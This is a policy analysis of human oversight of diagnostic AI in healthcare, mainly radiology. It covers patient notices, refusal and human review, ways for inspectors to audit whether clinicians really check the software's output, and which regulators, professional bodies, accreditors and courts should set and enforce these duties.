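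The Patients Association, a charity, surveyed people about AI in their own care and received 243 responses. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports that 71% rated it very important that patients are told about its use. According to EBO's *CEO of the Patients Association on AI and Patient Trust*, 49% believed that AI had already played a part in their care, but only 10% had been told so. EBO sells AI to health services and supported the study. People who answer a charity's survey on AI probably care about it more than most, and some of the 49% may have been wrong. Still, a patient who suspects that AI is involved and can't find out is worse off than one who has read a three-sentence explanation.

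Group discussions give a better idea of what people want after they have had time to think. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that the Health Foundation ran with the polling company Ipsos for the Commission in March and April 2026. Seventy-eight people from Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York took part. They were chosen to broadly reflect the wider population, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They put accuracy first, treated human oversight as a condition for using AI at all, and ranked both above faster adoption. They also wanted stricter rules for riskier uses and did not want any group of patients to get worse care because of AI.

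Seventy-eight people can't represent the country, and they discussed how to regulate AI, not what a radiographer should tell someone with a cough. Their priorities are still relevant to the choice between the four acts. People who care most about accuracy and oversight may be content with a notice that a radiologist reads every film, provided the notice is true. The endoscopy survey that Baydili and colleagues cite also supports this, since patients who want a doctor to oversee the AI are not asking for care without it. The charity coalition National Voices held smaller workshops for the Commission with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. Participants wanted plain language, a person to talk to and a way to opt out, and they cared more about who would answer for harm than about technical explanations.

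People who took part in a dialogue about AI scribes particularly wanted to be able to opt out of them in sensitive consultations, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026). This suggests that patients' wishes depend on the situation as much as on the technology.

In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) chose participants whom larger surveys tend to miss. Of the 20 people in their UK study, 17 belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. The researchers asked them to imagine DAISY, a prototype that questions emergency patients through a tablet, measures their vital signs and suggests possible diagnoses for a clinician to approve or reject. Participants were cautiously in favour of medical AI, but all had concerns, including loss of autonomy and people being shut out by language, disability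 or lack of technical skill. They thought regulators were mainly responsible for addressing these concerns. The study is too small to show how common such concerns are, but it does show why a notice in small English print would fail some of the patients with most reason to worry.

### Whether anyone can really refuse

Yu proposes that patients should be able to know about the AI, decline or contest its use, and reach a human who can change the outcome. But Yu concedes that a right to refuse is "meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists". Whether one exists depends on what the software replaced.

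In the X-ray hospital, the software replaced nobody. The radiographer could switch it off for one patient, and a radiologist would read the film in order of arrival. The patient might wait half a day longer for the report and would lose the software's second check, which sometimes marks a cancer that the radiologist misses. A patient who refuses should hear about both disadvantages in a sentence or two. Offering this choice takes little effort, so the hospital has little excuse for withholding it.

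In the Danish screening programme, a woman with a low score who refused the software would need a second radiologist, and radiologists are scarce there. The choice may still be a real one, because radiologists still do the first reading for women with high scores and could take on a few more. The programme could probably cope if one woman in a hundred refused, but if a third did, it would have to make them wait or stop offering the choice. A region could deal with this by publishing the expected wait for a reading by two humans and updating it as demand changed.

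The objection is most serious where software has replaced every human reader. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe chest X-ray screening for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where programmes use software because radiologists are scarce. One product, CAD4TB, can run in remote places without an internet connection or a trained reader. In an early Tanzanian study, given one person with tuberculosis and one without, it ranked the person with tuberculosis higher 84% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

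According to Brown and Yamoah, these patients don't learn that software has analysed their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. Their evidence comes from published studies and deployment guides, not patient interviews, so some health workers may well mention the software. The lack of a formal procedure is still a reasonable concern, because a patient who is wrongly cleared goes home untreated and can infect others.

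They propose three minimum requirements: consent that covers the autonomous system, a human who can override it, and explanations suited to local conditions. The override is the hardest to provide in a programme that exists because there are no human readers. If the law gave patients a right to a radiologist, the programme might have to close, and many more cases of tuberculosis would go undetected. The programme could instead offer a laboratory test of sputum for the bacteria to anyone who declines the software or doubts its result. This would cost far less than a radiologist in every village, and patients could refuse the software and still be tested.

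Patients can be notified that they are dealing with AI even when no radiologist is involved. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana that take people's symptoms by phone and advise them whether to seek care. The first message could identify the chatbot as software and include a nurse's phone number. Some of these users have no clinician involved at any point, so only they can question the advice.

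### Asking for a person to look again

UK data protection law already lets people ask for human intervention when a significant decision about them had no meaningful human involvement. A cancer all-clear from a filter might well qualify. In the X-ray hospital, a radiologist has read the film, however briefly, so the law probably gives the patient no further right, and the hospital itself would have to set any duty to look again.

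Such a duty could catch errors as well as respect autonomy. Yu describes patient agency as a potential safety mechanism. For example, patients who have had a chest X-ray know whether their cough has gone away, information that neither the software nor the radiologist has. When both have missed a tumour, a rule about disagreements between them can't help, but a request from a patient who is still coughing might, if the tumour is visible on the X-ray.

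The second radiologist would need to read the film without seeing the first report or the software's output, because otherwise the review would probably repeat the mistake. If one patient in a hundred asked for a second reading, a hospital with 480 films a day would have about five extra readings, or 15 minutes of work. If one in five asked, it would have 96, which is more than a full session. Requests would probably come mostly from confident, well-informed patients. Yu warns that the patients who stand to benefit most from equal rights find them hardest to use. The hospital could reduce this problem by letting family doctors make requests for their patients.

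Patients should also hear, without having to ask, when the software marked something and the radiologist saw nothing. Most people would care more about this than about the fact that the hospital uses AI. But such disagreements are common, and telling every patient immediately would frighten many who are well. It makes more sense for the second reader to review the case before the patient is told. The patient can then hear what the software marked, what the two radiologists concluded, and what to do if the symptoms continue.

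These duties might look like this in the X-ray hospital, with invented time limits:

| Duty | Person bound | Trigger | Act and time limit | Exceptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reception manager | Arrival for an X-ray | Give the patient a printed notice before the X-ray | Emergencies: within 2 days afterwards | Spot checks at reception |
| Explanation | Doctor who gives the result | A second reading after the software and the radiologist differed | Tell the patient what each found, along with the result | The patient has asked not to know | Entry in the record |
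| Route without AI | Radiographer | The patient declines | Explain the costs, then switch the software off before taking the film | A life-threatening emergency | Setting logged for that film |
| Human review | Head of imaging | A request from the patient or their doctor | Have a new radiologist reread the film within 2 working days | Two radiologists have already read it | Times of request and report |

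The table doesn't cover patients who can't use these rights by themselves, such as children and adults who are confused or unconscious. Yu also points out that a teenager and a parent may disagree about AI. The hospital could give the notice to whoever consents to the X-ray and let that person refuse, as already happens with other choices about care. This would settle who signs, but some teenagers would still be unhappy with the arrangement.

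### Notices that nobody reads

If hospitals reduce disclosure to one line at the bottom of every letter, such as "We may use AI in your care", it will be easy and accurate but tell patients almost nothing. Such lines get little attention, as website privacy notices show. A longer notice would not necessarily be better. In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures.

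Yu wants disclosure to describe what the AI does in the patient's care. The X-ray hospital could do this by telling patients: "Software will check your X-ray and may move it up the queue. A radiologist reads every X-ray. The software is called [name]. If you would rather we didn't use it, please tell the radiographer."

Spot checks can confirm that reception hands out the notice, but not that patients understand it. The hospital could phone thirty patients a month and ask whether a person had read their X-ray. If ten of them thought a computer had made the diagnosis alone, the manager should rewrite the notice or have staff read it aloud. Thirty calls are too few for precise percentages but enough to show when the notice isn't working, especially if the hospital includes patients who don't speak English at home.

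Specific wording is also easier to check than the vague line, which stays true whatever the hospital does with its software. If the hospital began to use the software as a filter, the sentence about the radiologist would become false, and any patient or inspector who knew of the change could point that out.

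## What an inspector can measure

An inspector who visits the X-ray hospital can read its records and run tests, but can't see whether a radiologist is paying attention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the ways of checking human oversight on a scale. The scale runs from a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether the software has a stop button, to an experiment in which overseers work with the software for a while and someone counts how many of its errors they catch. A checklist is inexpensive, but a hospital can satisfy every item and still miss tumours. An experiment needs specialist staff, and its result may not hold in another department or after a software update.

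### Time stamps, reading order and written reasons

A reporting system can log when a radiologist opens a film and when they sign the report. An inspector can use these time stamps to find some careless readings. If the gap is three seconds, the radiologist didn't examine the whole film in that time, though they may have looked at it earlier. A long gap doesn't show that the reading was careful, because the film may have been open while the radiologist was on the phone.

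One short reading time is also weak evidence of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that a single decision will rarely prove bias, because proof usually takes many data points. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps for signs of poor attention. If a radiologist's reading times dropped sharply at the end of every shift, an expert would have some evidence of it.

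The log can also prove that the radiologist saved a finding before opening the AI's output, but not that the finding was more than a placeholder. To check for placeholders, an inspector can compare first findings with final reports. If a radiologist's first finding is "normal" on every film, and the final report says "suspicious" on exactly the films the software marked, the first findings are almost certainly placeholders. A radiologist who sometimes records a tumour the software missed, or keeps a finding the software contradicts, is probably reading the films.

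In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. An auditor can check a reason such as "old scar, unchanged since 2019" against the earlier film. If the same reason keeps coming up, the software may have a fault. But a radiologist who agrees with the software usually writes nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends documenting reasons for agreement too, and auditing some agreements for rubber-stamping. With 480 films a day, radiologists who had to explain every agreement would soon fall back on a stock phrase. The system could instead prompt for a reason on one film in twenty, chosen at random.

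The inspector also has to sample both the films that the software marked and those it didn't. In guidance on hiring, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because the machine's score was low. A radiologist could similarly study the marked films and click through the rest, and an inspector who sampled only marked films would miss the careless readings. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends sampling a fixed share of the logs, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome.

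### Override rates

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is nearly useless without the context of each override. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) proposes both as measures of human oversight, along with how well clinicians' trust matches the software's reliability. EDPS lists the override rate as a possible performance indicator.

Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and errs on 50. A clinician reviews them all, corrects 60% of the errors (30) and wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct outputs (38). The override rate is 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. Twenty of the software's errors remain and the clinician has added 38, so 58 results are wrong after the review, compared with 50 before it.

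Other reviewers could have exactly the same override rate:

| Reviewer | Software errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| A very good reader | 45 | 23 | 6.8% | 28 |
| The clinician in the example | 30 | 38 | 6.8% | 58 |
| Someone overriding at random | About 3 | About 65 | 6.8% | About 111 |

The general condition is short. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. Review removes *e* × *c* errors per scan and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it helps only if

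*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. To break even, the clinician would have to catch 76% of the errors or cut wrong overrides to about 3.2%.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on it. If the software erred on only 20 scans in 1,000, the same clinician would correct 12 of those errors but add 39 new ones, leaving 47 errors instead of 20. This clinician improves on the software only if the software errs on more than one scan in 16.

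Laux and Ruschemeier worry that measures against automation bias could make people discount good outputs. Under the formula, even a small rise in wrong overrides can outweigh the benefit of such a measure. A warning that raised the clinician's catch rate from 60% to 70% would remove five more errors, but if it also raised wrong overrides from 4% to 5%, it would add nine or ten.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. It also assumes that someone knows the true answer, and that the software covers the whole question, whereas a radiologist also looks for broken ribs and other things that the software may not detect. The least realistic assumption is that every error does equal harm, since a missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary CT. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if the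 average error it removed was at least 1.3 times as harmful as the average error it added. A department should therefore count missed cancers and false alarms separately, and decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

### Auditing the overrides

When there are only two possible answers, the condition means that more than half of the overrides must be right. An inspector can test this without knowing how often the software errs. Experts reread the 68 scans without knowing which answer came from the software, and count how often they agree with the clinician. The doctors in Wies and colleagues' melanoma study would have failed this test because most of their overrides were wrong.

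The experts also have to reread some agreements to find the errors that the clinician missed. In the example, 20 of the 932 agreements are errors. A 10% sample would contain about two of them, with roughly a one-in-eight chance of containing none. Rereading 68 overrides and 93 agreements at three minutes each takes about eight hours, or two reading sessions, which a hospital could probably manage once a quarter.

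If a single such audit found that 30 of 68 overrides were right, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 32% to 57%, so the department couldn't tell whether its overrides were doing harm. Four audits with the same result would narrow the interval to about 38% to 50%, which is barely enough to tell.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* treats repeated override patterns as warning signals that should prompt a review. This seems right, because a sudden rise in overrides may mean that the software has drifted, and the EDPS advises against using any system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing override rates between groups of staff. If senior specialists override most alerts and junior doctors accept most of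 them, the alerts may be too imprecise, or the junior doctors may need training.

An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), cites 2018 EU guidelines under which an organisation can't escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. A radiologist who never overrode the software in 5,000 films would fit that description, but so would a careful radiologist whose software had made no errors worth correcting.

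### Planted cases

A planted case removes this ambiguity because the hospital knows the right answer beforehand. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives its reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as the tests harm nobody and don't disrupt the operators' work. Neither document reports results from a clinic.

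A radiologist who catches 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. A radiologist who would catch only 45% in the long run would still score 12 or more about one time in eight. If ten equally good radiologists took the test, the best and worst scores would typically differ by six or seven cases through luck alone, so a hospital's ranking of its staff on such scores would mostly reflect chance.

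The results are much more useful when a department pools them. If ten radiologists together catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. That is narrow enough to show that the department falls well short of an 80% target, or that a new screen layout has made a large difference. The calculation treats the 200 readings as independent, so each radiologist should get different films. Otherwise a few unusually hard films could lower everyone's score.

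To estimate what share of the software's errors one radiologist catches, to within ten percentage points either way, a hospital would need to plant about 92 errors. Reading those films would take less than five hours, so the main obstacle is realism rather than cost. At the rates in the LungIMPACT trial, a radiologist who reads 5,000 films a year sees about three cancers that the software has called normal. Planting 92 more would make such errors about thirty times as common as in ordinary work, and the radiologist would presumably become more suspicious. The test would then measure how well the radiologist performs when expecting errors, which is probably better than usual.

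A hospital also needs to plant some films on which the software is right, because someone who overrides everything will catch every planted error. Twenty of these films are far too few, however, because a radiologist who wrongly overrides none of them could still have a long-run rate of wrong overrides as high as 17%. The quarterly audit of real overrides is a better check for this mistake.

### What happened to the patients

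*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. By that definition, later outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether oversight worked. If a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer eight months after a "normal" report, experts can reread the film and judge whether the tumour was visible. They should receive it mixed in with other films, because a tumour is much easier to see when you know it is there.

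Hospitals learn of some outcomes late and never learn of others because the patient went elsewhere. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for breast screening, where women often wait two years or more between rounds and a missed cancer may come to light after eighteen months. If the hospital has deleted its logs by then, it can no longer establish what the software showed the radiologist. Hospitals should keep logs for at least as long as they follow their patients.

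The log also has to connect the reading with the outcome. Kirchhoff and colleagues list what this requires, including the software's version, what it displayed, to whom and when, what that person did, and how long the follow-up lasts. Shojaei and colleagues would add the software's confidence score and the scanner's settings. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, want a record of who overrode the AI. Even a complete log doesn't prove what caused an outcome. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that deaths and readmissions depend on many things besides the software, and that the time until someone acts on an alert is easier to attribute to it.

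Records of what patients were told are weaker evidence, because a template may automatically record that every patient received the notice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that patients may rarely request a human review because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them, rather than because they are content. It recommends also checking how long reviews take, how often they change the result, and whether a different person carries them out. An inspector could phone the hospital to check whether staff can explain how to get a second reading.

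### Putting the evidence into an argument

None of these measures is enough alone, so a hospital needs a way to combine them. An assurance case does this by breaking a main claim into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. Researchers at the University of York have extended such cases from safety to ethics.

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) sets out an argument that it is ethically acceptable to use Dora, a voice agent that phones patients after cataract surgery to ask about their symptoms and that twelve NHS trusts had commissioned. "Ethically acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably object. The supporting claims are that Dora brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm, doesn't unduly restrict anyone's autonomy, and spreads the benefits and burdens fairly. The evidence included a comparison with an ophthalmologist who didn't know Dora's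 decisions. Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%, so it picked up most patients who needed attention and wrongly referred about one in seven of the others.

The claim about autonomy was harder to support. Kaas and colleagues split it into five parts, including whether people can consent to Dora and whether they can intervene. Patients can intervene by hanging up. Clinicians don't personally consent, because their employer makes that decision, and they have little power to step in once they have handed over a list of patients, since Dora may be phoning 80 people at once. Kaas and colleagues concluded that frontline clinicians could become moral crumple zones, and that the developer and hospitals had considered risks to clinicians less thoroughly than risks to patients.

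This result is useful because checking whether a stop button existed would not have revealed it. But the findings were interim and came from four workshops among the researchers, half of whom worked for Dora's developer. In 2025, Ibrahim Habli from the York group and his colleagues published a broader template, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which treats safety together with issues such as privacy and equity.

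The X-ray hospital could build a case for the claim that its radiologists' review makes reports more accurate than the software's outputs alone. The thresholds here are invented:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists have time for each film | Session lists | More than one session in 20 exceeds 80 films |
| They form their own view first | First findings compared with final reports | First findings change almost every time the software disagrees |
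| They notice most of the software's errors | Planted cases, pooled over a year | The department catches fewer than half |
| Their overrides do more good than harm | Experts' blind rereading | Half or fewer are right |

The last column matters most. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that a hospital could defend it in hindsight as the best possible. This is much harder to do if the hospital has written down beforehand what would prove it wrong.

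### What inspectors ask for now

Current schemes are mostly at the checklist end of the scale. England's care inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), sets out what it expects of family doctors in *GP mythbuster 109*. According to HTN, CQC inspectors look for a hazard log, risk assessments, a trained person in charge of clinical safety, and evidence of human oversight from the practice's own audits and incident log. A practice could meet all of these requirements without anyone knowing what share of the AI's errors its doctors catch.

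CQC was still developing its assessment framework for AI in June 2026 (HTN, *CQC progresses regulatory model and assessment frameworks for AI*, 2026). It does not assess or approve particular technologies (Mills & Reeve, *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence*, 2026), so its inspectors are unlikely to run tests with planted cases, but they could ask hospitals for the results of such tests.

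Radiologists' professional bodies go further. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance, departments should track how often staff disagree with the software. The American College of Radiology has launched a registry, Assess-AI, to monitor how products perform across many practices. Both measures are better suited to finding faults in the software than in clinicians' review of its output.

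An outside regulator can at least detect the worst failures. In March 2026 the ICO reported on more than 30 employers using automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Although hiring differs from radiology, a person who approves a machine's results without checking them leaves similar traces in both.

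### When people work to the measure

The usual objection to all this is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Kirchhoff and colleagues apply it to notes that AI drafts and doctors edit. A note that a doctor accepts unchanged may contain an error, and a heavily edited one may be better, but a hospital that rewarded editing would get a lot of pointless rewording. They therefore oppose using the amount of editing as a target on its own for managing performance or paying hospitals. (Two of them work for a company that develops diagnostic software, which has its own interest in how hospitals measure such products.)

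Radiologists could respond to targets in the same way. If the X-ray hospital demanded an override rate of 5%, they would make a burst of overrides at the end of each month, on films where overriding made no difference.

Planted films are harder to game than some other measures. A radiologist can do well on them without reading them properly only by recognising them as planted or by calling every film suspicious. The hospital can prevent the first by getting films from elsewhere and using each only once, and the audit of overrides will expose the second. It also helps to rotate the measures without notice. If radiologists don't know whether the auditor will check reading order or reread agreements in a given quarter, the easiest way to do well on both is to read the films properly. Rotation makes it harder to compare one year with another, so the hospital should keep at least one measure constant,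 preferably the pooled catch rate.

Auditing departments instead of individuals removes much of the motive for gaming the measures, and the small sample for each individual is another good reason to do it. But a department's score could hide one dangerous radiologist among nine good ones, so a very low individual score should lead to a larger private test, not to discipline. Managers may then game the measures, for example by giving the planted films to their best readers, so someone outside the department should assign the films.

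All of this takes time away from patients. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* lists the extra workload of human oversight among the risks of AI. If the hospital can't spare two sessions a quarter for the audit, it should probably drop the compulsory written reasons before it drops the rereading, because rereading tests whether the review works.

Staff must also be able to report errors safely. EDPS recommends that operators have the authority to halt a whole system without reprisal, and that failures lead to a search for causes instead of a scapegoat. If reported errors lower a department's score, people will stop reporting them, and a department with two reports a year will look safer than one with forty. Planted cases can help show whether staff are under-reporting. If ten radiologists each meet about three cancers a year that the software called normal, and they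 catch 60% of planted errors, they should have about 18 real errors to report each year. If they report none, the inspector should ask why.

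## Who should write and enforce the duties

Who writes a duty largely determines whom it binds and what happens when someone breaks it. For example, if the X-ray hospital's radiologists report none of the 18 errors they should have noticed, an inspector from the Care Quality Commission can ask the hospital why. But the inspector can't suspend a radiologist, which is a professional regulator's power, make the manufacturer change the software, which is a device regulator's, or award money to a patient, which is a court's.

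### What medicine has and AI development lacks

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, many of which resembled the four standard principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacks four things that help doctors act on principles.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's developers owe that duty mainly to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was mostly about doing good and avoiding harm, and respect for patients' autonomy grew later, partly in response to scandals. Over that time the profession developed ways to put its principles into practice, such as ethics committees,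 licensing and peer review of difficult cases. The profession can also hold its members to account. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas the main professional bodies in computing can only expel a member, who can still write software.

Mittelstadt's argument points towards having medical regulators govern AI, though Mittelstadt doesn't draw that conclusion. If principles work only where institutions can specify and enforce them, it makes sense to start with institutions that have already done so. Medicine turned "respect autonomy" into working rules about consent, so it could presumably turn "oversee the AI" into rules about reading a film.

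This inference is reasonable for clinicians' conduct but weak for the software. The GMC can act against a radiologist who never examines the films, but it can't order a manufacturer to hide the software's output until the radiologist has saved a finding. Mittelstadt's own proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding organisations, as well as individuals, accountable for ethical failures, both of which would cover people whom medical regulators don't.

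Medicine's record is also mixed. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out the ethics of research on people, are among the profession's tested methods, but both were written only after terrible abuses. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that having a professional code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built the code into their culture and enforced it.

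Developers of diagnostic AI differ less from clinicians than AI developers in general do, because makers of medical devices already needed approval in 2019 and the EU AI Act will add to their duties.

### Comparing the rule-makers

| Rule-maker | Expertise | Legitimacy | Speed | Reach | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Mostly borrowed | Elected | Slow to amend | Anyone | Whatever it enacts |
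| Device regulator | Software and testing | Powers from statute | Slow rules, faster safety notices | Manufacturers | Refusing or withdrawing approval |
| Professional regulator | Clinical conduct | Powers from statute, some lay members | Years between codes | Clinicians with a licence | Conditions, suspension, loss of licence |
| Professional body | The specialty's daily work | Its members | Months to years | Members directly, colleagues indirectly | Expulsion |
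| Accreditor | Hospital systems | Usually private | Months | Hospitals that want its approval | Withholding approval |
| Hospital | Its own staff and scanners | An employer's authority | Days or weeks | Its staff, and suppliers by contract | Retraining, dismissal |
| Court | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Independent, gives public reasons | Years after the harm | Whoever the patient sues | Damages |

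The bodies that know most about reading X-rays can impose the fewest sanctions, while the legislature can bind everyone but knows little about the work. This is a good reason to have different bodies write the duties and enforce them. For the recording rule, radiologists would decide whether reading first is good practice, a manufacturer would build the hidden screen, and a hospital would choose the time limit. A regulator would act only if a radiologist persistently ignored the rule.

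Device regulators are the obvious choice for the manufacturer's part, but they leave a lot to others. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses its enforcement on AI that works without a physician in the loop. Where there is a physician, more of the checking falls to that person, who often has little evidence to go on. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* cites a review of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list, of which 505 reported a clinical performance study. Only 12 of the 903 devices reported a randomised one, if the percentages refer to the studies, or about one device in 75. (Unpublished evidence may exist.)

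### A statute that binds the clinician

Texas law places duties on individual clinicians. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they stay within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell their patients that they use AI for diagnosis.

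The statute sets consequences for violations, which professional guidance usually does not. The responsible agency must investigate any credible allegation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. After three violations, the agency can suspend or revoke a licence.

The bill's original duty was easier to check because it specified the review's purpose and deadline. It would have required practitioners to review all information from the AI for accuracy "for that patient" before entering it in the record. A House amendment replaced this duty with the reference to the Medical Board's standards. The Board can update its standards without a new law, which is useful because the Texas Legislature normally meets every other year. But the duty is now only as precise as those standards. It's also unclear whether "records created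 with AI" includes a report that a radiologist writes with the software's marking in view.

A radiologist may never meet the patient, which makes a duty to disclose AI use hard to carry out. A second Texas law partly solves this problem. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, since January 2026 providers of health services have had to disclose AI use clearly when care begins, with limited exceptions for emergencies. A hospital can meet that duty at reception. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* describes both laws as in effect, so Texas doctors have two overlapping duties to tell patients about the same software.

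A legislature has the best claim to speak for the public, but that claim is weaker when one bill covers several subjects. S.B. 1188 covers AI, where providers store health records, and how those records state a patient's sex. The House passed it by 86 votes to 49, but members voted on the whole act, so nobody can tell how many supported the section on AI.

### How a regulator disciplines a clinician

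Complaints to the General Medical Council (GMC) usually come from patients, colleagues or employers. Staff sift them and investigate the more serious ones. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, then decide whether to close the case, warn the doctor, agree restrictions with the doctor or send the case to a tribunal. The tribunal decides what happened and whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. If it is, the tribunal can impose conditions on the doctor's work, suspend the doctor or remove them from the register.

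The tribunal asks whether the doctor is fit to practise now, so a radiologist who missed one tumour, admitted it and retrained might receive no sanction. In *Calhaem v General Medical Council* (2007), the High Court held that a single negligent act is less likely than several to amount to misconduct, unless it is particularly grave. Discipline therefore suits patterns of conduct better than single errors. The log that a recording rule creates could be used to show the GMC such a pattern.

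In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. Delegates from the country's 70 boards adopted joint advice on AI in April 2024, according to their federation, FSMB (2024). The advice is not binding until a board adopts it. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) notes that boards regulate doctors, not the tools they use. It holds the doctor "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and treats a failure to apply human judgement to any AI output as a breach of professional duty.

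Some of the advice is that doctors should be prepared to give a reason for following the AI, but should document their reason for departing from it and be ready to defend it. Since only disagreement requires a written reason, a busy doctor saves time by agreeing. A board would do better to ask for the doctor's own finding in every case.

The FSMB also expects doctors to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output, even when the algorithm is too complex for anyone to understand. A radiologist could only guess why such software had marked a patch of lung, and a board could not judge from that guess how carefully the radiologist had looked. Records are a more promising basis for enforcement. The boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate medical records, so enforcing a duty to record a finding would fit work they already do.

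In May, FSMB (2026) announced a working group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no supervision by a doctor. The boards' authority is most in doubt for this kind of AI. Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the suspension of a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy went ahead with it, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). Renewing prescriptions isn't diagnosis, but a board would face the same difficulty with software that cleared X-rays by itself, because there would be no human reader to discipline.

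### How guidance gains force without a sanction

A royal college can't remove a clinician's licence, but its guidance can affect whether the clinician keeps it. Suppose the Royal College of Radiologists advised its members to record a finding before opening the software's output. Many hospitals would copy the advice into their own policies, which they can enforce as employers. If a radiologist ignored the advice and missed a tumour, expert witnesses would cite it as evidence of what competent colleagues do. The radiologist would need a good explanation, such as an urgent flag, and might be punished by an employer, a tribunal or a court.

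Guidance can do this only if it describes an act. In September 2026, the American College of Physicians published a position paper with three ethical "guideposts". ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026) lists them as relationality, self-governance and competence. An expert witness would struggle to say whether a three-second glance at a film breached any of them.

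Accreditors influence hospitals in a similar way. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include technology companies. The guidance covers seven areas, including governance, monitoring, training and the confidential reporting of safety events. It recommends that hospitals name the people responsible for monitoring each tool and check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, but it sets no interval for these checks. Under the guidance, patients should hear about AI "when appropriate", a condition that hospitals could interpret almost however they liked.

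The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certificate based on this work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't certify any product. A New Jersey network became the first to earn it in July 2026, only ten months after the guidance (Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026)). A hospital that fails or never applies faces no penalty beyond not having the certificate. The Joint Commission would have far more power to enforce these requirements if it made them part of ordinary accreditation, which Palmieri and colleagues describe as a precondition for billing insurers.

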